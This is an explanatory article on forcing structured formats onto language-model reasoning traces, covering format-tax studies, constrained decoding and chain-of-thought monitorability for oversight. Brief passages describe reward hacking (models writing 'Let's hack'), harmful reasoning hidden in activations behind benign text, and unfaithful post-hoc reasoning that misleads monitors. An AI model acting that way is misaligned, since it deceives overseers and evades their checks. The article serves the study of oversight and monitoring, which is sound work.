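# Costs and benefits of forcing machine-checkable structure onto model reasoning traces

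## What it means to force structure onto a reasoning trace

Large language models produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one and adds it to the text. The model then uses the longer text to compute the next set of probabilities. Models usually do better on multi-step problems if they write out intermediate work before they answer. Researchers call this intermediate text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

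Developers, outside evaluators and automated monitors read traces to catch mistakes and misconduct. Most traces are free-form prose with no fixed layout. A structured trace follows a set form, such as a list of typed steps or an object in JSON (a standard notation for data with named fields), so that ordinary software can find its parts and test some of them. Engineers already require such forms for the answers that models pass to other programs. Requiring them for the reasoning as well may reduce accuracy, and it may produce an orderly record that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

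### Why overseers read traces

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long trace before it acts or answers. The training is often outcome-only, meaning that the reward depends only on the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that this makes the trace unusually informative. Because the trace isn't rewarded for looking good, it may contain things that training penalises in the output, such as an intent to misbehave. A trace from an ordinary model asked to think step by step lacks this advantage because it is part of the output, which training has pushed to look helpful and harmless.

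Model architecture is another reason to read the reasoning trace. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. The model could in principle give words private meanings there, but Korbak and colleagues note that pretraining on human writing leaves a strong tendency to use them much as people do.

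Some tasks are hard enough that the model must write out its reasoning, and it often does so on easier tasks too. It does this less dependably on easier tasks, but the traces have been useful in both cases. For example, models that exploit a flaw in their reward function have written "Let's hack" in their traces. The same paper lists three limits: the trace is an incomplete record, a model can do harmful reasoning in its activations (the numbers inside the network) while the text looks benign, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

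### One problem, written three ways

Take a short word problem: Maya buys 5 packs of 12 pens and gives away 17 pens. How many pens does she have left? A free-form trace might run:

> Five packs of 12 make 60 pens. She gives away 17, so 43 are left. The answer is 43.

A simple program can extract the last number from a reasoning trace and compare it with a known answer. It might also recognise an equation if the model writes one. Checking anything more, such as whether "so 43 are left" follows from the earlier steps, requires a person or another language model.

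The second version puts the same words into JSON:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "Five packs of 12 make 60 pens. She gives away 17, so 43 are left.",
  "answer": 43
}
```

A schema for this object, a machine-readable statement of its fields and their types, would require a string called "reasoning" and an integer called "answer". Software can confirm that both are there, but this doesn't check the content of the string, which could be unrelated to the problem. The check on the number is also limited. The schemas described in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide do not support numerical minimums, so a request for an integer would allow an answer of −43 pens. This is a very common way to "structure" reasoning, but it leaves the reasoning itself as free text in a labeled field.

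In the third version each step has a type, and its inputs refer to numbers in the problem or to earlier steps:

```json
{
  "steps": [
    {"id": "s1", "op": "multiply", "inputs": [5, 12], "result": 60},
    {"id": "s2", "op": "subtract", "inputs": ["s1", 17], "result": 43}
  ],
  "answer": "s2"
}
```

A short program can now redo the multiplication and subtraction, and check that every input comes from the problem or an earlier step and that the answer is the result of a step. This is a real improvement over the labelled string. The program still cannot check whether "gives away" calls for subtraction, because that depends on the English sentence and the program has only the steps.

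Much published practice falls between the last two versions. A maths example in OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide solves 8x + 7 = −23 in five steps, each with an "explanation" and an "output", and arrives at x = −15/4. An algebra package could test whether each output is equivalent to the one before, but the schema doesn't, because it declares both fields as strings. OpenAI warned when it launched the feature that a model can still get a step of an equation wrong inside valid JSON (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024).

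### Asking, masking and training

The easiest way to get a structured trace is to ask for one in the prompt, describing the format and perhaps giving a few examples. The model may not comply, however. An older GPT-4 model scored under 40% on OpenAI's 2024 tests of complex schemas.

Developers can also train the model to follow formats. OpenAI did this with a GPT-4o model released in August 2024, and compliance reached 93%, which OpenAI judged too low for software that fails on any formatting error. It then added constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would violate the format, and compliance rose to 100%.

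Constrained decoding needs a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. The provider's software converts the developer's schema into a grammar, and after every token it works out which tokens may come next. The allowed tokens depend on what came before, so an opening brace is allowed at the start of a JSON object but not in the middle of a field name.

Suppose the model is writing the second version of Maya's problem. It has finished the "reasoning" string and just written the name "answer" and a colon, and the schema requires an integer next. The probabilities below are invented and, for simplicity, cover only five tokens.

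| Candidate token | Model's probability | Allowed by the grammar | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.45 | no | 0 |
| `43` | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| `The` | 0.15 | no | 0 |
| `60` | 0.06 | yes | 0.15 |
| `77` | 0.04 | yes | 0.10 |

Left alone, the model would most likely open a quotation mark and write the answer as a string. The mask sets that token and "The" to zero, which removes 0.60 of the probability. The three surviving tokens add up to 0.40, and a set of probabilities has to add up to 1, so the software divides each survivor by 0.40. This is renormalisation. In symbols, for an allowed token t,

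p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(s) over all allowed tokens s),

and p′(t) = 0 for a blocked one. Before the mask 43 was five times as likely as 60, and it still is. The mask carries no information about pens. Had the model put 0.30 on 77 and 0.04 on 43, the wrong answer would have come out at 0.75 by the same arithmetic. The ratios between survivors hold within one step only, and a long run of such steps can shift the odds between whole answers.

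Products tend to combine these methods, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. When a developer turns on constrained decoding for Claude, Anthropic also adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two effects by running the same format-requesting prompt with and without constrained decoding. They left out constrained decoding without format instructions because it produced incoherent output.

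Training can shape the content of a trace as well as its syntax. With a process reward, developers reward the intermediate steps themselves, for instance for being short, valid or in a certain style. Korbak and colleagues warn that this might make a trace less faithful to how the model reaches its decisions, because the text must then satisfy the reward as well as help produce a right answer. They leave the question open and say such training could also make models reason more safely. Their concern applies directly to rewards for well-formed steps, which change the model itself rather than just a single output, as a prompt or a mask does.

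### Where the structure sits

It matters a good deal which text the format applies to. A developer can leave the trace alone and constrain only the final answer, so that Maya's 43 arrives as an integer. The developer can also constrain reasoning in the visible output, as in both JSON versions above, or the separate thinking text that a reasoning model writes before its visible output. Most experiments on structured output concern the visible output, and few involve the thinking text.

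When a model reasons inside its visible output, the order of the fields matters. The model writes from left to right, so a "reasoning" field can help with the answer only if it comes before the "answer" field. Anthropic keeps fields in the order of the schema, except that required fields come before optional ones. If a developer lists "reasoning" first but makes it optional, with "answer" required, the output will still parse, but the model will give its answer first and then argue for it.

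Current commercial APIs constrain the visible output. For Claude, Anthropic states that the grammar does not apply to thinking and that its state resets between sections, so the model can think freely and still end in the required format. OpenAI presents its schemas as a way to structure the model's response to the user. A reasoning model that thinks freely and then fills in a schema is an example of delayed structure, in which the format is applied only after the reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' formulation, the model first samples a trace r from its ordinary distribution given the prompt, then samples the output x under the mask, given r and the prompt.

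Users also cannot see the text that the grammar leaves unconstrained. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* guide, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no thinking text by default. OpenAI also hides its models' raw reasoning tokens, including those of GPT-6.2 Astra, but bills for them and provides a summary to developers who opt in.

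A reasoning model has usually finished thinking before it fills in a "reasoning" field in an output schema, so the field holds a second account written for a reader. In 2024 OpenAI recommended adding such a field to improve the final answer. On several recent Claude models, asking for one can now trigger a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* guide lists a "reasoning", "thinking" or "trace" field in JSON output as a common cause and suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

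The material available for a format check depends on who is checking. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks the material an overseer might have by its closeness to the computation: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and an explanation written for users. Each step away from the computation can lose information. A summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that would have shown how unsure the model was, and it may be more coherent than the original. Researchers with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can work with the raw trace and the activations. An ordinary customer of a closed model gets a summary or an explanation, and a format check on either one tests only that document.

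### Parseable, valid, faithful, monitorable

People often conflate four properties when they describe what a structured trace is good for. A trace is parseable if software can split it into its parts. It is valid if its steps follow from the problem and from one another, regardless of what the model computed internally. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if an observer can detect the behaviour of interest by reading it.

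A trace can easily be parseable but invalid. If the typed version of Maya's problem used "add" instead of "subtract", the second step would read 60 + 17 = 77. Every field would have the right type, the inputs would refer to actual numbers and earlier steps, and the sum would be correct. A program that redoes the arithmetic would accept the trace, even though the step should subtract the pens because Maya gave them away.

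A trace can be valid without being faithful. Suppose the prompt ends with the remark "my teacher says it's 43", and the model adopts that number. It then writes the correct multiplication and subtraction steps because that is what a solution looks like. A perfect checker that understood the story as well as the arithmetic would pass this trace. But the answer came from the remark, and if the teacher had said 41, the model might have answered 41. According to Li and colleagues, ruling this out requires that the activations encode the content of a step and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. Faithfulness is therefore a relation between the text and something outside it, so inspecting the trace alone cannot establish it, however strict the grammar.

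A faithful trace may still be no use to a monitor. The model might reason in a private shorthand that no reader can decode, or the monitor might not be good enough. Li and colleagues provide evidence on the latter from reasoning models' free-form thinking text on tasks about security flaws in code. They found a direction in the activations of one model, DeepSeek-14B, that was associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step played some part in the answer, but it doesn't prove that the traces were faithful.

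They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the model's answer and the reference answer, and asked it to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using structured fields that a program could parse. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, the jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the model had argued that null characters hidden in a string would make the function strlen underestimate the space needed for a copy, causing an overflow. All three jurors accepted this argument, which is wrong because strlen and the copying functions stop at the same null character.

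The four properties also don't form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. In a second experiment in the same paper, the models answered factual questions with and without a hint from a supposed authority, much like the teacher's remark. A monitor correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, even though seven separate analyses of model internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change and the faithfulness of the traces remained unverified. However, the set of cases was small, and a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

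Monitorability is always relative to a monitor and a property being monitored. Li and colleagues define it for a given class of monitors, which must detect a given property more accurately than a baseline on held-out test cases. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of it: legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, roughly whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Structure can improve legibility, since a list of labelled steps can be easier to follow than a page of false starts. Its effect on coverage is doubtful, because a schema can require a field to exist and be a string without ensuring that it contains the consideration that decided the answer.

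### The question in two parts

Requiring structured output can make a model less accurate. The usual measure of this loss is the format tax, which is accuracy with free-form output minus accuracy with a required format on the same problems. Lee and colleagues found an average loss in every open-weight model they tested, but little or none in most recent closed models when they only asked for the format. These results cover visible output, so they don't show what would happen if a grammar or a reward imposed structure on the thinking text, where a reasoning model does the reasoning its output depends on.

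The other question is how much structure helps oversight. Constrained decoding almost guarantees that a trace can be parsed, except when the model refuses or its answer is cut off at the length limit. Typed steps also allow a partial check of validity, which covers more of the reasoning when more of the problem can be expressed in typed form. Neither guarantees that the trace is faithful or monitorable, so experiments have to show whether a monitor catches more by reading the structured trace than by reading prose.

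## Asking for a format and enforcing it: studies from 2024 to 2026

Early experiments on the format tax often changed the request for a format, its enforcement and the rest of the prompt together, so they found large losses but couldn't show which change caused them. Later experiments tested the request and its enforcement separately, and the most thorough of them traced most of the loss to the request.

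In these studies, researchers formatted the models' visible output. The reasoning usually sat in a free-text field beside the answer, as in the second version of Maya's problem. Some models also wrote thinking text first, which the researchers left unformatted.

### The losses of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five small or inexpensive models of the time: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. None was a reasoning model, so any written reasoning had to appear in the visible output.

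Three of the tasks needed several steps. GSM8K is a collection of school maths problems much like Maya's. In Last Letter Concatenation, the model joins the last letters of a few names, so that Ian, Peter, Bernard and Stephen give "nrdn". In Shuffled Objects, it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. In four other tasks the model only had to pick a label, such as one of 49 diseases for a patient profile.

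The researchers compared ordinary prose with three kinds of structured output. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON but not any particular fields. For the second, less strict kind, the prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML with a given schema (XML and YAML are also notations for labelled data). The least strict, called NL-to-Format, was a form of delayed structure in which the model answered in prose and then converted its answer. The schemas had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, and each score is an average over several wordings of the prompt.

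The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right for the three models with published JSON-mode scores.

| Model | Task | Prose | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
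| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally do more damage to reasoning. Most results in the table fit that conclusion, but Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than when merely asked for JSON, and Gemini gained almost 12 points on Last Letter when asked for JSON. Scores also varied widely across prompts. GPT-3.5 averaged 25.2% on Last Letter, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so the wording mattered about as much as the format.

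On labelling tasks, by contrast, structured output often improved accuracy. Gemini's accuracy at diagnosis rose from 41.6% in prose to 84.9% in JSON mode. The researchers suggest that JSON mode reduced errors by narrowing the set of possible answers.

When a format was requested but not enforced, the largest drop was Claude 3 Haiku's on GSM8K, from 86.5% to 23.4%. Much of this drop seems to come from broken syntax rather than wrong arithmetic, because 60% of those outputs did not parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema, Haiku scored 87.0%. Llama lost 42 points on Last Letter even though only 0.15% of those outputs failed to parse, so broken syntax doesn't explain that loss.

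### An answer with no reasoning before it

The near-zero scores in JSON mode have a simpler explanation, at least for GPT-3.5. Tam and colleagues found that all of its Last Letter responses put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, although JSON mode allowed either order. The model therefore gave its answer before writing out any reasoning.

Because the model writes from left to right, reasoning in that position cannot help with the answer. Write q for the question, r for the reasoning and a for the answer. If the reasoning comes first, the model draws

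r from p(r | q), then a from p(a | q, r).

If the answer comes first, it draws

a from p(a | q), then r from p(r | q, a).

In the second case, the model generates a without conditioning on r. It has to get from the four names to "nrdn" without writing any intermediate steps, because it spells out each name only after giving the answer.

The order of the fields matters for oversight as well as accuracy. The JSON standard treats an object's fields as unordered, so a program that loads the output and looks up "reason" and "answer" will accept either order and may not preserve the original one. A reader who sees only the loaded fields could mistake a justification written after the answer for the reasoning that led to it. The order is easy to check, and a checker meant to assess the reasoning should check it in the raw text.

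Enforcing a full schema can set the order of the fields, which JSON mode does not do. Tam and colleagues later ran GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's schema enforcement, and most of the loss in accuracy disappeared. The model scored 86.1% on Last Letter, against 83.1% in prose and 76.0% in JSON mode. It scored 91.7% on GSM8K, against 94.6% in prose, and 81.8% on Shuffled Objects, against 82.9% in prose. These gaps are small compared with the variation between prompts.

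### The reply from .txt

The company .txt, which sells constrained decoding, published a rebuttal by Will Kurt titled *Say What You Mean*. Kurt examined the recorded data and argued that the 2024 comparison was unfair because the structured and prose runs used different prompts. One of the JSON-mode prompts for Llama contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, give a schema or mention JSON. The prose prompt he examined specified the expected format.

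Kurt also objected to how the researchers extracted answers. They had Claude 3 Haiku pull the final answer from each response and called this a "perfect text parser". Kurt scored one set of Llama's recorded prose responses in three ways, and the score varied by up to 26 points depending on the parser. A strict text pattern gave 35%, Haiku gave 57%, and a few looser patterns he wrote himself gave 61%. The strict pattern had missed answers such as "e-S-S-E".

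Tam and colleagues used a model to read the answers because a strict pattern would have penalised prose for trivial deviations. They chose Haiku by comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, which matched human readers on 97.7% of 300 responses. But developers usually adopt a format to avoid needing a model for this step, and the prose scores benefit from having one.

Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Structured output scored higher than unstructured on all three tasks, with 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects. For Last Letter, he wrote a new prompt with a worked example in the required format. His schema put the reasoning first, capped it at 250 characters, and required an answer of exactly four capital letters.

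The rerun covers one model and comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so a four-point gain is six more correct answers, and the post reports no significance test. The rerun is still good evidence that the drop to 7.6% was avoidable.

Kurt's rerun does not rule out that JSON lowers accuracy compared with prose. The 73% and 77% scores on Last Letter both came from a prompt that asked for JSON, and only the enforcement differed. Kurt also tested prose, which scored 66% without enforcement and 68% with it, but that prompt was built quite differently. The two sets of results could both be right, because the 2024 experiment changed the requested format, the enforcement and the wording together, whereas the rerun kept the requested format fixed.

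### Matched prompts, and models before and after tuning

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed the complaint about unequal prompts in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, published in the findings of the EACL conference. They asked GPT-4o for reasoning and then an answer in prose, JSON, XML or YAML, with the same components in each prompt. In the main experiments, they specified the format only in the prompt. They also varied the instructions by telling the model to act as different characters, such as a chef, a detective or a judge, so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing.

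They compared formats question by question with McNemar's test, which ignores questions that the model got right in both formats or wrong in both. Suppose it got b questions right only in prose and c right only in JSON. If the format makes no difference, b and c should be about equal, and the test measures how far apart they are:

(b − c)² / (b + c).

The study ran the test for each version of the instructions and pooled the results. The main finding was that format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

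Yuan and colleagues tested eight datasets with three formats, which makes 24 pairs, and judged each pair at two thresholds of statistical significance, 5% and 10%. The five positive scenarios come from only three pairs. JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%. Both results were significant at both thresholds, so each counts twice. YAML also lowered accuracy at predicting whether code compiles, from 83.1% to 79.1%, but this was significant only at the 10% threshold. With 24 tests at that threshold, one would expect two or three false positives even if format never mattered.

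So there is little sign that requiring a format generally lowers GPT-4o's accuracy. But "no causal effect" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and some of the tests could not have detected a moderate one. On questions about running computer networks, accuracy was 25% in prose and 33% in JSON, but there were only 40 questions. On GSM8K the model scored about 95% in every format, which leaves little room for a difference. The researchers scored only the answers and left the quality of the reasoning for later work.

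The result doesn't hold consistently across models, even within one family. GPT-4.1, the successor to GPT-4o, fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on Shuffled Objects when asked for JSON. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 100% on the same task in all three formats. Small open-weight models were more sensitive to format, which is consistent with the finding in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) that a format that is harmless for a strong model can badly hurt the performance of a weak one.

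Results may also vary with a model's training. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared eleven open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, including both kinds. Its main test was SQuAD, in which the model answers a question from a passage. The JSON version had a single "answer" field, so the format covered an answer with no written reasoning. The researchers introduced the request for JSON and its enforcement together.

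All six instruction-tuned models lost accuracy on SQuAD, by between 2.4 and 11.3 points. Results for the five base models were mixed, although the paper's summary describes base models as often benefiting. Llama 3 8B rose from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral 7B from 64.7% to 71.5%, while the other three fell by 17 to 34 points. The scoring may slightly favour prose, because it counts an output as right if the correct phrase appears anywhere in it, and a wordier output is more likely to include that phrase.

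In a follow-up test, Schall and de Melo kept the enforcement but used the ordinary prompt, which didn't ask for JSON. Most models did worse, and a few became useless. The Mistral base model fell from 71.5% to 4.6%. But the tuned version of Mistral lost only about three points, and Phi-3 improved, so some models can adapt to a mask that the prompt doesn't mention.

In the other, they added a "thinking" field before the answer, and all eleven models got worse, with Phi-3 falling from 63.2% to 36.8%. This may not contradict the lesson about field order, because SQuAD questions need little multi-step reasoning and the researchers had capped outputs on them at 64 tokens. If that cap still applied, a long explanation could have used up the space for the answer. They also compared the new field only with constrained output that lacked it, so the drop may come as much from explaining as from JSON.

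Schall and de Melo suggest that the mask pushes models toward less likely text. As evidence, they show that the first token of an answer had a lower probability under the constraint. But they measured this only on questions that the model got right in prose and wrong in JSON. A model tends to assign lower probability to its wrong answers, so this sample would show some gap whatever the cause.

### Separating the request from its enforcement

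Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models and four closed ones in JSON, XML and two document markup formats, Markdown and LaTeX. They ran each prompt that asked for a format with and without constrained decoding. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles about working out who owns what from a list of clues. The fourth task was open-ended writing, which another model judged.

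Each format again had a field for reasoning and a field for the answer. The prompt always contained the task, and could also contain the grammar, some worked examples or both. The free-form baseline had the task alone. If A is accuracy, the whole loss splits into two parts:

A(free) − A(enforced) = [A(free) − A(requested)] + [A(requested) − A(enforced)].

The first bracket is the drop in score from asking for the format, and the second is the further drop from adding the mask with the prompt unchanged. Averaged over the open-weight models, with both the grammar and examples in the prompt, the drops were 3.9 and 1.6 points.

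The researchers also ran McNemar's test on 72 combinations of open-weight model, reasoning task and format, and found a significant effect in 39. Requesting the format had a significant effect on its own in 36 of these, and enforcing it had a further significant effect in 12 of the 36. In the other three, only enforcement had a significant effect.

Enforcing the format with a mask raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but it did not recover the accuracy lost by asking for the format. Accuracy was 61.5% for free-form output, 57.3% when the format was requested, and 55.7% when it was also enforced. Adding examples or a description of the schema did not recover the loss either. The scoring accepted right answers even in a broken format, so compliance could rise without accuracy rising. Software that discards output it can't parse might still get more usable answers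 with the mask.

Lee and colleagues had the same parsing problem that Kurt had pointed out. Their first scorer for the maths problems used fixed rules, and it missed correct answers more often when they were wrapped in markup. When they replaced it with a model that judged whether two answers were equivalent, the measured loss on maths fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scorer.

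The next table shows each model's free-form accuracy, averaged over the three reasoning tasks, and the change in points when the researchers only asked for a format and when they also enforced it. Thinking was off throughout, so the models wrote their reasoning in the visible output.

| Model | Free-form | Requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
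| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Asking for a format did not lower the three newer closed models' scores on average. Some scored higher on the logic puzzles, and GPT-5.4 nano improved by 13.5 points with JSON. The researchers read a sample of those cases and found that the free-form failures were mostly real reasoning errors, so the template seems to have helped the model work through the clues in order. Nobody outside the companies knows why these models handle format requests better, though they may have been trained specifically on structured output or may be more capable in general.

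GPT-5.4 nano is also the exception under enforcement. It did fine with JSON, but on the maths problems it lost 59.4 points under an XML grammar and 28.7 under a LaTeX one. It stopped working through the problems. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and in place of an answer it wrote things like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," which the grammar accepts. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same XML prompt where GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%, so the grammar itself does not prevent correct answers. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON and that the skill did not transfer. For the Claude and Grok models, enforcement was available only for JSON, so it is not known whether they share the weakness.

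The small average loss from masking is consistent with the proof in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that a mask should not hurt when the prompt and expected output match the grammar. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on three models, with enforcing JSON hurting accuracy more on average than asking for it. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

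Most of this disagreement comes from Llama. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and their results for it nearly agree, since enforcement lowered its score by about two points in the table above. Lee and colleagues did not test a Llama model, and the results from others who did are hard to reconcile. When Yuan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for JSON without enforcing it, its GSM8K score fell from 84.1% to 60.3%, counting only outputs that parsed. Kurt found that enforcement slightly helped the earlier Llama-3-8B. The prompts and software differed between these experiments, and Llama models of this size seem unusually sensitive to such details. It is fair to blame the prompt for the average open-weight model's lower scores, but a developer would have to test the particular model and grammar in use.

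### Why delaying the format helps

Changes in output length may help explain why asking for a format lowers accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free-form and structured outputs, each pair answering the same question. The structured output was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free form became wrong most often, over 40% of the time, where the format shortened or lengthened the output the most. The pattern looked almost the same with and without the mask.

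This is a correlation, and some answers would have changed anyway because the researchers drew only one random sample per question. A causal link is plausible, though, because a model that writes less before it answers has fewer intermediate results to work from. Structure also helped in some cases. On the logic puzzles, Nemotron 3 Nano sometimes began its free-form answers by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and got stuck with its early guesses. The JSON reasoning field led it to go step by step, and its accuracy rose.

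If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, doing them one after the other should remove it. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the two-pass version, the model first solves the problem with no mention of a format, and a second call turns the answer into JSON or whatever the developer needs. With a for the free-form response and x for the formatted one:

a from p(a | task), then x from p(x | a, task, format).

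In the other version, the format request is in the prompt from the start, but the model thinks freely before it writes its visible output.

The two-pass version and thinking both recovered most of the loss on reasoning tasks. Compared with formatting in a single pass, the two-pass version significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 cells and worsened it in 2, while thinking improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11. On the logic puzzles, for instance, Qwen3-8B had lost about 11 points in a single pass. With two passes, it scored about one point above its free-form baseline. With thinking, it scored about one point higher when its output was formatted than when it was free-form.

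Thinking works even though the model can see the format request the whole time, so the request alone can't explain the harm. The request seems to have had little effect on the thinking. The amount of thinking on a question was similar whether or not a format was requested (a correlation of 0.72 over more than 28,000 pairs), and at most about 3% of thinking sentences contained words related to formatting. When the model began its formatted answer, it already had a worked solution to copy from. This would also explain why format made little difference to o3 in the study by Yuan and colleagues.

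The idea of writing freely first and formatting afterward goes back to the 2024 experiment, where NL-to-Format scored nearly the same as plain prose for most models. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, presented at ICML in 2026, builds it into constrained decoding by having the model write an unrestricted draft before converting it. For essays and reports written in LaTeX, Lee and colleagues found that a second pass recovered only part of the lost quality and that thinking did not close the gap. A second pass also requires a second model call and roughly twice as many tokens.

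### What the format covers once it comes late

Delaying the structure preserves accuracy because the format doesn't constrain the reasoning, but for the same reason, delaying it does little to make the reasoning checkable. In Maya's problem, a schema on a reasoning model's output would cover the final answer, 43, but not the steps that led to it.

A format that starts after the thinking ends leaves the thinking text nearly unchanged, which is fairly good news for an overseer who reads the trace. The developer gets parseable answers, and the overseer loses almost nothing if they can see the thinking, though customers of closed models usually can't.

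A different problem with the two-pass version is that its "reasoning" field can look like the trace but be a rewrite of it. The second call does not always copy faithfully. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored about seven points higher after conversion than its free-form baseline, so the second call must have changed some answers or put them where the scorer could find them. But in one LaTeX set-up, where Lee and colleagues gave the same model the grammar without examples, it scored 36 points lower on the logic puzzles after conversion than in free form.

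An overseer who uses two passes should therefore keep the original draft and compare its answer with the one in the formatted record. This is easy to automate when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. Comparing the reasoning is much harder, because the second pass can drop a doubtful step or repair a wrong one and still end in the same answer.

A developer who wants checkable reasoning steps has to either impose the structure while the model reasons, or translate the reasoning afterwards and find a way to trust the translation. The format tax measured so far is a poor guide to how much the first option would reduce performance. A free-text field inside a JSON object is about the lightest structure one could impose on reasoning, and Lee and colleagues warn that more complex schemas could give different results. Schall and de Melo saw steep losses when they asked for several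 answers in one JSON object, with tuned Mistral falling from 73.7% to 47.3%, but the model was also answering several questions at once.

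## Two proofs about what a grammar can cost

Experiments measure how a format affected particular models on particular prompts, but two theorems apply more generally. The first shows that a strict grammar can prevent a model from solving a problem it could otherwise solve. The second shows that blocking tokens never makes a correct answer less likely, as long as the grammar allows that answer. The theorems are consistent because the first concerns a model with no room to reason, while the second concerns a model that has already finished reasoning.

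### A grammar that admits only the answer

In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) asked what a model can compute when the grammar accepts only final answers. Their example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether you can drive from s to t on a map of one-way streets. The answer is yes or no, so the grammar allows only one token, and the model has to decide in one pass through its layers.

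The proof relies on a limit on what a Transformer can compute in one pass. It assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its internal numbers, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a threshold circuit of constant depth can reproduce the computation such a model does to produce one token. A threshold circuit is a network of gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Constant depth means that the longest path through the network stays the same length however large the input is.

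Now suppose the longest string in the grammar has N tokens and the circuit for one token has depth d. Stacking N such circuits gives the whole answer at a depth of about N × d, which is constant because N and d are both fixed. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve. Reachability is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL, and the theorem assumes that the two classes differ, as most theorists believe. If they do, no model of this kind can solve reachability for maps of every size when it must answer at once, however well it is trained.

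A model that writes freely does not face this limit. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a Transformer that simulates it by writing one token for each step. Banerjee and colleagues use this result to extend the grammar. If G is the grammar of final answers, the new grammar accepts R followed by G, where R is any sequence of tokens that stand for machine steps. The constructed model's output already fits this grammar, so the mask doesn't change it and the model keeps its full ability.

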